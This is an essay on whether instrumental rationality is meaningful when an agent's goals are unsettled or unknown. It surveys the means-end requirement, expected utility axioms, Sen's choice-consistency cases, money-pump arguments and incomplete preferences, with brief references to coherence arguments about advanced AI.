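# Whether instrumental rationality is meaningful when an agent's goals are not fixed or known

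## What instrumental rationality is, and how goals can be missing

An agent is instrumentally rational to the extent that she chooses means that suit her goals, given what she believes. Philosophers often call these goals "ends", and they usually separate the choice of means from the question of which ends are worth having. Almost all of them count instrumental rationality as part of practical rationality, the rationality of action and decision, and some, following David Hume, think it is the whole. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, contains a mathematical version of the same idea. In either version, we judge an action against something, normally the agent's goal, and it is unclear what that judgement means when the goal is unknown, unsettled or changing.

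Suppose a chess player gives away her queen early in a game and gets nothing for it. The move is a blunder if she wants to win, but sensible if she is playing against a child and wants to encourage him. The position on the board is the same in both cases, so a spectator who calls the move irrational is assuming that she wants to win. *In Defense of Wasting Time*, a Los Angeles Review of Books review of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's book on games, includes a similar case, in which a father plays checkers with his child and may not be trying to win.

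### The means-end requirement

Jonathan Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and then does nothing about it, which is instrumentally irrational. On the usual account of what goes wrong in such cases, a person violates the means-end requirement when she simultaneously intends a goal, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. *Structural Rationality*, by Kiesewetter and Worsnip, describes someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, yet does not intend to get on her bike.

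The wording is deliberately narrow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a case for each restriction. A traveller who intends to go to Alaska can refuse to fly there without being irrational, because she may plan to go by sea. The means must therefore be one she thinks necessary. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth must intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain she knows she will cause, since it will come whether or not she intends it. A first-year student who intends to earn a doctorate need not intend, today, to hand in the final paperwork. Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, concluded that real opportunities for this kind of irrationality may be very rare.

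The requirement also concerns intentions, not desires. Way argues that people often have conflicting desires and that there is nothing wrong with this. Someone may want both to finish a paper tonight and to see the last showing of a film, and she will fail to take the means to one of them. The chess player may want both to win and to please the child. She becomes irrational only if she intends to do one of these and then refuses to do what she believes it requires.

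A person caught in the conflict can get out of it by intending the means, dropping the goal, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary. The shopper can get on her bike, decide not to shop today, or conclude that the shop is near enough to walk to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, abandoning the belief seems a worse response than the other two, and abandoning the goal can seem more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. An observer may also be unable to tell whether the shopper has quietly dropped her goal or still has it but fails to act on it, since in either case she may be sitting at home with the bike in the hall.

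Intending a goal and believing that some means is necessary for it does not imply that you ought to take that means. Way gives the example of a student who intends to pass a class and believes that she can pass only by cheating. Her attitudes clash if she keeps the intention and the belief but does not intend to cheat. Still, it would be strange if merely intending to pass meant that she ought to cheat. Several philosophers, including John Broome, therefore apply the "ought" to the whole combination: she ought not to intend the goal, believe the means necessary and fail to take it, all at once. She can comply by giving up the goal.

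This repair faces two objections. If the student cannot give up either the intention or the belief, cheating is her only way to comply, and the unwelcome conclusion seems to return. Niko Kolodny has also asked what reason anyone has to comply at all. An alternative is that we ought to take the means only to goals we ought to pursue. But Way points out that a man who decides against his better judgement to pursue an affair with his neighbour's wife still seems to be under some rational pressure to take the means. So does someone who picks the beach over the mountains when either would have been fine.

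Whatever the outcome of that dispute, saying that the student's attitudes clash is different from saying that she ought to take the means. To know what she ought to do, we have to know a good deal about her situation and about what is worth doing. We need to know much less to recognize a clash. As Kiesewetter and Worsnip explain, people who disagree about whether a goal is worth pursuing can still agree that someone is irrational to intend it and not intend the means she believes necessary, even if they know nothing about her circumstances. They do have to know what she intends, including what her goal is.

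### Preferences and expected utility

Intentions are all-or-nothing, while most choices involve risk and some trading of one good against another. Decision theorists therefore start from preferences. To prefer one thing to another, in their usage, is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. Preferences rank outcomes, which are the things that might happen, described in as much detail as the theory allows. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that a preferred outcome gets a higher number. The expected utility of an act is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

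EU(A) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that act A leads to outcome Oᵢ, and u(Oᵢ) is the utility of that outcome. Under expected utility theory, the agent should choose an act with the highest sum.

In the chess case, suppose the player thinks the child will win with probability 0.6 if she gives away her queen and 0.1 if she keeps it, and ignore draws. If she cares only about winning, her own victory has a utility of 1 and the child's has a utility of 0. Giving away the queen then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and keeping it has 0.9. If she instead wants the child to win, the utilities are swapped. With the same beliefs about the game, giving away the queen now has an expected utility of 0.6, and keeping it has 0.1.

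These sums need utilities that carry more information than a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles, each with an even chance of two outcomes. The outcomes have utilities of 2 and 4 in the first gamble and 0 and 5 in the second, so the first has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. But if the numbers only record an order, we can replace the 5 with a 10 without changing that order, and the second gamble then has the higher average, 5.

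Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the distances between outcomes by asking about lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The method is to find the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that otherwise yields Amsterdam. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its value is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

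In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow this kind of measurement. They assumed that the agent can have preferences over every lottery one could build from a given set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries, and they relied on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
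- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, there is some lottery over A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does so when each is the prize in a lottery with the same probability of winning and the same alternative prize.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if she always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from its scale and zero point, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. It is therefore meaningful to say that the difference in utility between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the difference between Bangkok and Cardiff, but not that she likes Cardiff twice as much as Bangkok or, without further assumptions, that she likes it more than somebody else does.

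Philosophers dispute all four axioms. The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave her with a sure loss. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous case against independence. In a draw with 100 tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many of them also prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay. Within each choice, those 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so independence requires people to ignore them.

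Completeness matters most when goals are unsettled. Someone may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty, and many philosophers see nothing irrational in that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most decision theorists require only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules.

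The theorem gives coherence a precise meaning, but its connection with means and goals is less obvious. It starts from preferences and yields a utility function. Some decision theorists think this function measures something real, such as the strength of the agent's desires. Others treat it only as a convenient way to represent her preferences, so they can't say that she prefers Cardiff because it has more utility. It is also unclear whether all of the many ways to have coherent preferences amount to preferring the means to one's goals.

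### Three ways a goal can be missing

The chess player knows whether she is trying to win, but the spectator does not. He could find out by asking her, if he thinks she will answer honestly. If he cannot ask, he has only her behaviour as evidence, and he may be trying to learn her goal and judge her competence from the same few moves.

The agent herself may not know her goals either, because she has not settled what she wants or has not yet discovered it. Brian Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses an experiment by Gregory Fischer and colleagues in which college students compared two job offers. One paid $31,500 with 15 days of holiday, the other $36,500 with 5 days. Most students chose the higher salary. Later they saw the first job again and had to name the salary at which a job with 5 days of holiday would be just as good. Most named a figure above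 $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first job after all. Kim cites many replications of such reversals and concludes that people often construct their preferences for the problem in front of them. He therefore thinks that instrumental rationality should start from the more modest demand of coherence within a single decision, relative to the agent's goals in that decision. The experiment supports the claim that the students had no settled exchange rate between money and holidays, but not that they were unsure whether they wanted money and holidays.

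Goals also change. Nguyen's games are an everyday example, since people often take up a goal because they will enjoy pursuing it. A student playing the board game Settlers of Catan with her friends wants sheep and wheat cards that evening but has no use for them the next morning. Our chess player might sit down to encourage a child and find, half an hour later, that she badly wants to win. Her preferences could satisfy all four axioms both before and after the change, because the axioms apply to preferences held at one time. It is much harder to say whether giving away her queen has turned out to be a mistake.

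An observer cannot always tell these situations apart. If the player gives away her queen and then fights for every pawn, she may have changed her mind, or she may have planned all along to give the child a head start and then play a proper game. She may also never have decided how hard to try.

### Judging, predicting and advising

How much a missing goal matters depends on what we use the concept of instrumental rationality for. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes three uses of expected utility theory: judging whether an agent acted rationally, explaining or predicting what she does, and helping her decide. These uses carry over to instrumental rationality in general. A good standard for judging acts may be a poor guide to making decisions. Thoma notes that people who are bad at working out expected utilities may do better by following simple rules, and an act can be the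 best one available even if the agent never calculated its expected utility.

Someone predicting the chess player's next move can often rely on a rough guess about her goal. The guess that she wants the child to win may be good enough even if she really wants to finish before dinner, as long as both goals lead to the same moves. A judge who relied on that guess might praise or blame her for the wrong thing. An adviser can ask her what she wants, but if she does not know, he may have to help her work out her goal before he can recommend a move. So whether instrumental rationality is meaningful without fixed or known goals may depend on whether we want to predict an agent's actions or to judge or advise the agent.

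Philosophers and economists have defended four main views. Some hold that we must know an agent's goals before we can judge her choices. Amartya Sen, for example, argued that a set of choices is consistent or inconsistent only by reference to something outside it. Many decision theorists think coherent preferences are enough for rationality, whatever they are preferences for. Followers of Donald Davidson and David Lewis believe we attribute goals and rationality together, by looking for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what someone does. Others maintain that a goal can be vague or not yet discovered and still be definite enough to guide action and to make some actions count as failures to pursue it.

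## The view that goals must be given first

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of behaviour that did not use the concept of utility. Later economists worked out exactly which patterns of choice could have come from a single preference ordering. According to Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, these results were so precise that people began to wonder whether they needed to mention preferences at all. Perhaps a person's choices are rational as long as they fit together in the right way, which an observer can check without asking what she wants.

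Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called this idea "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The statements "it is raining" and "it is not raining" contradict each other whatever the speaker's purpose. But someone who takes a pear on one occasion and an apple on another has not asserted anything, so her choices conflict only if she has a purpose that they cannot both serve.

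### Contraction consistency and Sen's cases

Sen's main target was a condition that looks hard to deny. Call the set of options available on some occasion a menu. Contraction consistency requires that anyone who chooses an option from a large menu also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. Someone who picks the apple when she can have an apple, a pear or an orange should still pick the apple when the oranges have run out. In symbols, if C(S) is the set of options she is willing to choose from menu S:

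If S ⊆ T, x ∈ S and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S).

The condition follows if she has one fixed ranking and chooses the best option available. If she ranks the apple at least as high as everything on the large menu, she ranks it at least as high as everything on the smaller one. The condition is also the weakest of the standard ones in this literature, so anyone who violates it violates the others too.

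Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, retell Sen's case of a guest at a party. He is offered a tray with several pears and one red apple, and he takes a pear. If there had also been a green apple, he would have taken an apple. He is then willing to take the red apple from the larger tray but not from the smaller one, which violates contraction consistency. His behaviour makes sense once we know that he would like an apple but thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind.

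In another case, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a slight acquaintance, but would have stayed away if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. Adding an option he doesn't want would make him give up the one he would otherwise choose. He wants tea in good company, and he would learn something about the company from the offer of cocaine.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had published a similar example in 1957. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish rather than steak. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also has frogs' legs and snails, and the diner switches to steak. He likes a good steak more than fish but thinks a mediocre restaurant would ruin it, and in his experience only good restaurants serve snails.

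Sen also considered a person who fasts when there is plenty to eat but accepts a little food when that is all there is. Her aim is to refuse a proper meal, which she cannot do when none is available. Baccelli compares this with Sen's example of a liberal reader under an authoritarian government, who reads the official newspaper as long as he could buy a dissident one. Once the dissident paper disappears, he reads nothing, because he does not want the government to choose for him. Sen (1997) wrote more generally in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may care about how a choice comes about and who makes it, as well as what they end up with.

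The apple is a better example than the tea or the steak, because the guest learns nothing important from seeing a second apple. Baccelli points out that the tea case depends on the order of the offers. If the acquaintance first offers both tea and cocaine and later offers only tea, the guest will presumably stay away both times, because he still knows what he learned about the host. Those choices don't violate contraction consistency. In the original order, the guest's beliefs change between the offers, but contraction consistency compares choices made with the same relevant beliefs. The guest's beliefs also change in the steak case. Bhattacharyya and colleagues draw a related distinction. We can describe wanting good company or a good steak without mentioning the menu, which only provides evidence about whether tea or steak will satisfy that want. But we cannot state the rule against taking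 the last fruit of its kind without saying what else is on the tray.

Baccelli therefore separates Sen's claim that every formal condition of consistency has exceptions from his claim that such a condition has authority only under some assumptions about what the person prefers. Baccelli's objection casts doubt on the first claim, but he thinks it strengthens the second. To explain why the tea case is not a true violation, we had to say what the guest cared about. If he had cared only about the tea, the offer of cocaine would have been irrelevant and his change of mind puzzling.

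### Which choices count as the same

An obvious reply to Sen is that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options, so the party guest never reversed himself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept this reply and give a general method for redescribing options. When an option x appears on two menus, A and B, the theorist first decides whether choosing x from A differs from choosing x from B in any respect that matters to the agent. The two count as separate options if it does and as one option if it doesn't. In the guest's case, the theorist would separate taking the last apple from taking one of two, and the guest can then satisfy contraction consistency.

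They nevertheless conclude that Sen was right. The theorist can use this method only if he knows that the guest cares about manners and what the local manners are. Perhaps the guest would take the last apple but leave the last mango to someone older. A theorist who thinks the guest cares only about which fruit he eats will treat all apples alike and find the guest inconsistent. The theorist has to decide what the agent might care about before he can apply the test.

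Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura had been more optimistic. They proposed treating impolite options as if they were not on the menu, which they thought made Sen's criticism compatible with the standard theory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break the rules. A guest who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though he would never take the last pear. So an observer who knows the rules of politeness cannot tell from them alone which fruit the guest has ruled out.

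This makes it hard to detect irrationality from behaviour. When someone's choices violate a consistency condition, either she is inconsistent or the observer has misdescribed how she sees the options, or both, and he cannot tell which from the choices alone. Because people can have any number of concerns, Bhattacharyya and colleagues doubt that he can ever be certain. At best, he can say that she is incoherent if his information about her concerns is correct and complete. They are just as critical of assuming that a hidden concern must lie behind every apparent inconsistency.

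The same difficulty arises if we start from preferences instead of choices. Before we can ask whether someone's preferences are transitive, we have to list the things she is ranking, and the list already reflects a view about which differences matter to her. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, includes the independence axiom among the conditions he has in mind, so his argument also applies to expected utility theory. He accepts that there are practical reasons for using such conditions, but denies that anyone can defend or even interpret them properly without an external reference.

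### Korsgaard on goals nobody can fail to pursue

Sen's cases all involve at least two choices, but the philosopher Christine Korsgaard has an argument that applies to a single act. When Way's smoker, who has decided to quit, lights a cigarette, she seems to fail at her goal. But suppose that a person's goal is whatever she in fact pursues. Then, at the moment she lights the cigarette, her goal is to smoke, and lighting it is an effective way to do that. Anything else she did would also serve the goal she had at that moment, so she could never fail to take the means to her goals.

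Korsgaard's opponents are empiricists in the tradition of Hume. According to Finlay's *Against All Reason?* (2023), this tradition explains what we ought to do by our desires and confines reason to matters such as working out how to satisfy them. Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997) that empiricists cannot explain how the requirement to take the means to our goals could guide us. If the smoker would comply with the requirement whatever she did, she could not use it to decide whether to light the cigarette. Her goal therefore needs some standing independent of what she does.

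A follower of Hume can reasonably answer this part of the argument by saying that the smoker's goal is what she most deeply or steadily desires, and that she still has this desire while she is lighting up. She can then fail to act on her goal, and her act is some evidence of what that goal is but does not settle it. Sen's point that people often have to choose before they have finished making up their minds supports this answer, since such choices may tell us little about what they want. Korsgaard's argument is therefore most damaging to those who equate a person's goals with what she does, a position Sen also attacked.

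Korsgaard draws the much stronger conclusion that there can be no requirement to take the means to our goals unless there are also goals we are required to have. This is attractive because if the smoker is free to drop her goal at any moment, she can say she has dropped it whenever she lights a cigarette. Unless something counts against dropping a goal, no one ever violates the requirement. Korsgaard thinks the requirement gets its authority from the agent's autonomy, which is roughly the power to govern oneself. She also thinks that the rationalist tradition, which derives the requirement from reason, fails to explain how the requirement could motivate us.

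This step is harder to accept. Someone who has picked the beach over the mountains, with no reason to favour either, still goes wrong if she intends to go and refuses to buy the ticket she knows she needs. We can say this only if we distinguish abandoning a goal from failing to act on it. She would have abandoned the goal if she had decided on the mountains instead, or had stopped planning for the beach and no longer felt that she was letting herself down. None of this means she is required to have the beach as a goal. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, also questions how to understand the choices on which an account like Korsgaard's relies. If choosing a goal means endorsing it, then a man who pursues an affair against his better judgement has not chosen it in the relevant sense, although he may be very skilled at arranging it.

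### Coherence within a single decision

Kim also thinks coherence is not enough without a goal, but he thinks no goal is required. His argument begins with the limits of human minds. Suppose rationality required one coherent set of preferences for every decision a person could face. She would need a view about winning a donkey in a blue hat, since someone might offer her one as a lottery prize. She would also have to compare outcomes described in too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. Kim compares this with asking people to rank ultrasonic dog alarms by how startling they sound and insisting that the ranking be transitive. The demand does not apply to people because they cannot hear the alarms.

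Limiting the demand to relevant outcomes helps less than one might expect. When someone decides how to spend a weekend, the relevant outcomes include the effects on her family, her work, and anyone she might meet, and those effects have further effects. Kim's solution is for her to adopt a goal for that decision and neglect everything else. The goal determines which of her values count and how she should trade them off.

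One of Kim's examples is an undertrained runner who values both success and health. Whether or not she finishes the marathon, she might end up healthy, in temporary pain or permanently injured. Given her values, finishing in good health is best, but those values don't determine whether she should prefer finishing with an injury to dropping out in good health. If her goal is to do everything she can to finish without lasting damage, she should rank finishing in temporary pain above dropping out healthy, and dropping out healthy above finishing with a permanent injury. If her goal were to finish no matter what, it would be irrational for her to prefer avoiding mild pain to finishing. Expected utility theory alone allows that preference if it coheres with her others. Kim's theory therefore requires more than coherence within the decision, though it requires much less across decisions.

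He uses this to argue that people can be more or less rational. A traveller who prefers London to Dubai, Dubai to Singapore and Singapore to London fails at the most basic level, and it is hard to say what she values. Someone indifferent between two bets with the same expected winnings, one with a guaranteed flogging, does better, because his preferences cohere if his only goal is to make money. His mistake was adopting such a narrow goal, since also aiming to avoid pain could not have left him worse off by his own standards. The students who reversed their preferences between two jobs may have made neither mistake. They could have been aiming to save money when they chose the higher salary, and to travel when they later put a price on the holidays. Kim thinks they still lacked a coherent strategy for evaluating jobs, but he is unsure how far we can reasonably demand one.

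The theory is a plausible account of how people with limited attention can be rational at all, but it makes goals so easy to adopt that Korsgaard's worry returns. If an observer may assign the students one goal for the first question and another for the second, he can do the same for almost any pair of answers. Kim says only that the students could have had these goals, and he admits that such goals may be hard to identify. He mentions an interview that is better evidence than the answers alone, in which a subject recognised that her answers were inconsistent and refused to change them, apparently because she thought the two tasks had different aims. He also cites an experiment in which reversals disappeared when the experimenters made subjects lose money through them. Those subjects seem not to have had two separate goals, or not to have cared about them enough to lose money.

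Kim and Korsgaard also disagree about how to criticise a goal. Kim treats adopting a goal as another decision, to which the same standard of coherence applies. This threatens a regress, because people would then need a further goal for choosing each goal. He suggests that they can stop the regress with a goal that supports its own adoption, such as being a good son, and he also doubts that rationality obliges them to continue it. Korsgaard thinks coherence among the goals people happen to adopt could never be a complete standard for criticising them.

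### Knowing the goal, or only what it could be

Sen's phrase "objectives, values, or norms" leaves open how much an observer has to know. Suppose we know that the party guest cares only about which fruit he eats, but we don't know whether he likes apples more than pears. We can still criticise him for taking a pear when there is one apple and an apple when there are two, because no ranking of fruit puts apples both above and below pears. We can make this criticism without knowing his actual goal, as long as we know some limit on what it could be.

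Bhattacharyya and colleagues rely on a limit of the same kind. In their method, the theorist says which choices count as the same, but does not have to say which are better. They illustrate this with a hostess who mentions that the apples come from her own trees. Taking a pear after hearing this may be just as rude as taking the last pear on the tray, but the theorist should still count the two choices as different, because different rules of politeness forbid them. The theorist therefore has to know what sort of thing the guest cares about, but not how the guest would rank the options.

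Consider the set of goals that an observer thinks an agent might have. The agent's choices are irrational relative to that set if no single goal in it would make sense of them all. Sen's explanations of his cases each supply a goal that does, such as having an apple without being rude. The more goals the observer includes, the fewer choices he can criticise, and if he included every conceivable goal, he might have nothing left to criticise.

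The limit could come from what is good rather than from the agent's psychology. According to Kim, John Broome holds that it is rational to prefer one alternative to another only if they differ in some good or bad respect. On that view, we could call someone irrational without knowing what she wants, if she prefers one of two options that are equally good in every way. But we would have to defend a view about what is good, and many people value the idea of instrumental rationality because it seems to let them avoid doing that.

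It usually takes more knowledge to approve of a choice than to criticise one. A guest who takes an apple from every tray, though he dislikes apples and has no other reason to take them, is consistent but choosing badly. We can see this only because we know what he dislikes. An observer can sometimes approve of a choice without knowing the exact goal, if that choice would be best for every goal the agent might have. Suppose a spectator knows that a chess player wants either to win or to finish before dinner. If she can checkmate on the next move, he can tell that she ought to do it. Giving away her queen might get her to dinner sooner but would probably lose her the game, so he would have to find out which she wanted before approving of that move.

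## The view that consistent preferences are enough

A traveller who prefers London to Dubai, Dubai to Singapore and Singapore to London seems irrational whatever she wants from a trip, because no ranking of the three cities matches her preferences. Many decision theorists generalise from cases like this and think an observer can fault an agent by comparing her preferences with one another, without asking what the preferences are for.

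This view is attractive because it lets an observer criticize an agent's preferences without saying what is worth wanting or guessing at a goal she may not have settled. She can't dismiss the criticism as an expression of his own values, since the preferences in question are all hers. He needs to know which options she prefers to others, but not why she prefers them.

It is less obvious why a cycle of preferences should count as a conflict. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, a book on the Humean conception of rationality, attributes the impression of conflict to a resemblance between preferences and logical statements. We tend to think that preferring F to G and G to H "implies" preferring F to H, and that preferring F to H contradicts preferring H to F. But preferences, like the choice of a pear in Sen's example, are not assertions, and a person can have all three of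 the traveller's preferences at once. Defenders of the view therefore have to explain what is wrong with cyclic preferences.

### Dreier on obeying the axioms

James Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, rejects describing the traveller as failing to maximise her utility. He observes that the technical terms of decision theory have no single agreed meaning, and that the right interpretation depends on what we want the theory for. An economist who wants to predict how corporations behave might take "utility" to mean profit. Dreier wants a theory of practical rationality. He is drawn to Humean views of it, and he thinks decision theory must play a very large part in them.

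On Dreier's reading, we construct an agent's utility function from her preferences, rather than treating utility as an independent quantity that she ought to maximise. We can construct the function only if her preferences satisfy the axioms. If they don't, she has no utility function and cannot follow the advice to maximise expected utility. If they do, she already ranks her options by expected utility and does not need the advice. Dreier therefore replaces it with "Attend to the Axioms".

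The holidaymaker in the earlier example is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. If she also prefers Bangkok to a lottery that raises the chance of Cardiff to 4/5, her preferences are inconsistent, because someone who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam should not think worse of a lottery when it gives her a better chance of Cardiff. We can't say that she has undervalued the second lottery, even though it has an expected utility of 0.8 and Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The figure of 0.75 comes from her answer about the first lottery, and we have no reason to trust that answer more than the other. She can revise either one. We can make this criticism without knowing whether she goes to Cardiff for the rugby or to see her sister.

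This reading doesn't explain why anyone should obey the axioms. Saying that agents who obey them get more utility would be circular, because only those agents have a utility function. The money pump argument is the most popular attempt at a better answer.

### Apples, bananas and cherries

Suppose a woman prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and would pay one cent to trade a bag of one fruit for a bag of another she prefers. She starts with a bag of apples and ten cents.

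1. A trader offers her cherries for her apples and one cent. She accepts, and now has cherries and nine cents.
2. He offers her bananas for the cherries and one cent. She accepts, and has bananas and eight cents.
3. He offers her the apples back for the bananas and one cent. She accepts, and has apples and seven cents.

She has the fruit she started with but three cents less. After two more rounds, she would have the same apples and only one cent left.

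A reasonable person could come to have such preferences, even though they may look too silly to matter. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, and each preference makes sense on its own.

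The fruit trader's profit depends on several assumptions. The woman's preferences must stay the same during the trades, because there would be nothing wrong with exchanging cherries she had grown tired of. She must also prefer more money to less and be willing to pay for each exchange. Gustafsson assumes that if someone prefers one thing to another, she would still prefer it if it were worse by some amount, perhaps tiny. Otherwise she could keep her cyclic preferences and avoid any loss by never paying to trade.

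AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes a similar series of trades and explains why losing money matters. The agent prefers any fruit to none and can buy fruit with money, so losing money means losing fruit. It also mentions that the agent might instead infer that if each exchange was an improvement, the whole series was too, and losing the money was good.

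The argument also assumes that she cares only about the fruit and the money. If she enjoys haggling, she may think the entertainment is worth three cents. One could also suppose that she ranks whole histories of trading, and then almost anything she does might be what she wanted. Gustafsson blocks this move with a rule that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires her to be indifferent between them.

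Gustafsson applies the rule to someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. She might explain that staying at home is cowardly when she could have gone mountaineering, but not when she could have gone to Rome. Gustafsson thinks she may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about what the alternative was in itself. This verdict is sensible, but reaching it requires some idea of what people may reasonably care about. The observer therefore still faces the problem that Bhattacharyya and colleagues raised about the party guest.

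### Agents who look ahead

The woman also treated each offer as if it were the last. Suppose instead that the trader tells her about all three offers in advance. This is a fairer test of her rationality, since anyone can lose to a trader who knows more than they do.

She can now reason backwards from the last offer. If she reached it with bananas and eight cents, she would pay a cent to swap them for apples. Trading her cherries for bananas would therefore leave her with apples and seven cents, while refusing would leave her with cherries and nine. She prefers the cherries, so she would refuse. She therefore accepts the first offer, knowing that she will pay one cent to swap her apples for cherries and then stop trading. The pump fails because she goes home with fruit she prefers to the fruit she brought.

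Gustafsson repairs the argument by rearranging the offers so that looking ahead leads to the loss. The woman again starts with apples and knows the whole plan.

- The trader offers to let her keep the apples and leave at once for one cent.
- If she refuses, he offers her bananas for the apples, free of charge. If she accepts, the trading ends.
- If she refuses again, he offers her cherries for the apples, also free. She can accept or go home with the apples.

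At the last stage she would take the cherries. So at the middle stage she would in effect be choosing between bananas and cherries, and she would take the bananas. At the start, then, she is in effect choosing between bananas and keeping the apples with one cent less, and she pays the cent. But if she had refused all three offers, she would have kept the apples without paying.

The woman could not rely on herself to refuse the later offers, so it may seem that she was right to pay. Gustafsson agrees that paying seems rational given her preferences, but he is criticising those preferences, which are the reason she could not rely on herself. He also designed the scheme so that every choice that backward reasoning recommends would end the trading. She therefore has to trust her own rationality only at stages she could reach without making a mistake. In another scheme, the trader repeats offers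 she has refused, and she has to assume that she would choose rationally even after choosing irrationally.

This argument relies heavily on three principles. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free. The second is that what you should choose at any stage depends only on what you can still get. The third is that if some possible situation would force you to be irrational, your preferences are irrational even if you never face it.

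Because of this last principle, Gustafsson does not have to show that cyclical preferences are likely to cost anyone money, but anyone predicting an agent's behaviour needs to consider how likely such losses are. AI Impacts argues that the prospect of loss will make an agent more coherent only if the agent can detect the problem and alter its preferences, the chance of loss is large enough to matter, and the agent responds to that chance by wanting to become coherent.

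### Dominance and the ranking it needs

The objection is that the woman chose one plan when a better one was available, and it would apply even if the trader made no profit. One plan dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some.

Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the woman gets apples or bananas. Under one plan she pays nothing. Under the other she gets the same fruit but pays a cent if the coin lands tails. The free plan does equally well on heads and better on tails, so it dominates the other. An observer who knows little about her goals can still criticise her for choosing the plan with the charge, because he doesn't need to know which fruit she prefers or how likely the coin is to land heads.

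But he still has to know that she would rather have bananas and a cent than bananas alone. If she is trying to get rid of her small change, she ranks those outcomes the other way, and the plan with the charge dominates the free one. We cannot say that one plan does better than another in some case until we know how the agent ranks their outcomes in that case. Dominance therefore requires part of the agent's ranking, though not all of it.

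It is hard to say how someone with cyclical preferences ranks the outcomes. The woman in Gustafsson's scheme could end up with apples, bananas, cherries, or apples and one cent less. Whichever she gets, she prefers one of the others. The objection that she could have had something she preferred therefore applies to every outcome and gives her no reason to avoid paying the cent in particular.

Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) defines a dominated strategy in a way that avoids this difficulty. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. The apples with one cent less leave the agent with less money than the original apples and are no better in any other way. Bananas and apples differ in taste, so neither need dominate the other. The definition works because it refers to the particular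 things the agent cares about, as well as her preferences between whole outcomes.

### Thornley on preferences with gaps

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes completeness as perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out that standard theory does not guide people who think two goods cannot be compared in value, although incomplete preferences are common in ordinary life. They argue for revising the theory to cover such people.

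Thornley illustrates the idea with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither to the other, and may still have no preference if a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two pots that each held ten dollar bills would make her prefer that pot. Because it doesn't, she has a gap in her preferences and violates completeness.

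Thornley disputes a claim he finds in much writing on AI safety, that certain theorems show any agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. He examines the theorems people cite and finds that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which concern sure losses from betting, restrict an agent's degrees of belief but not her preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

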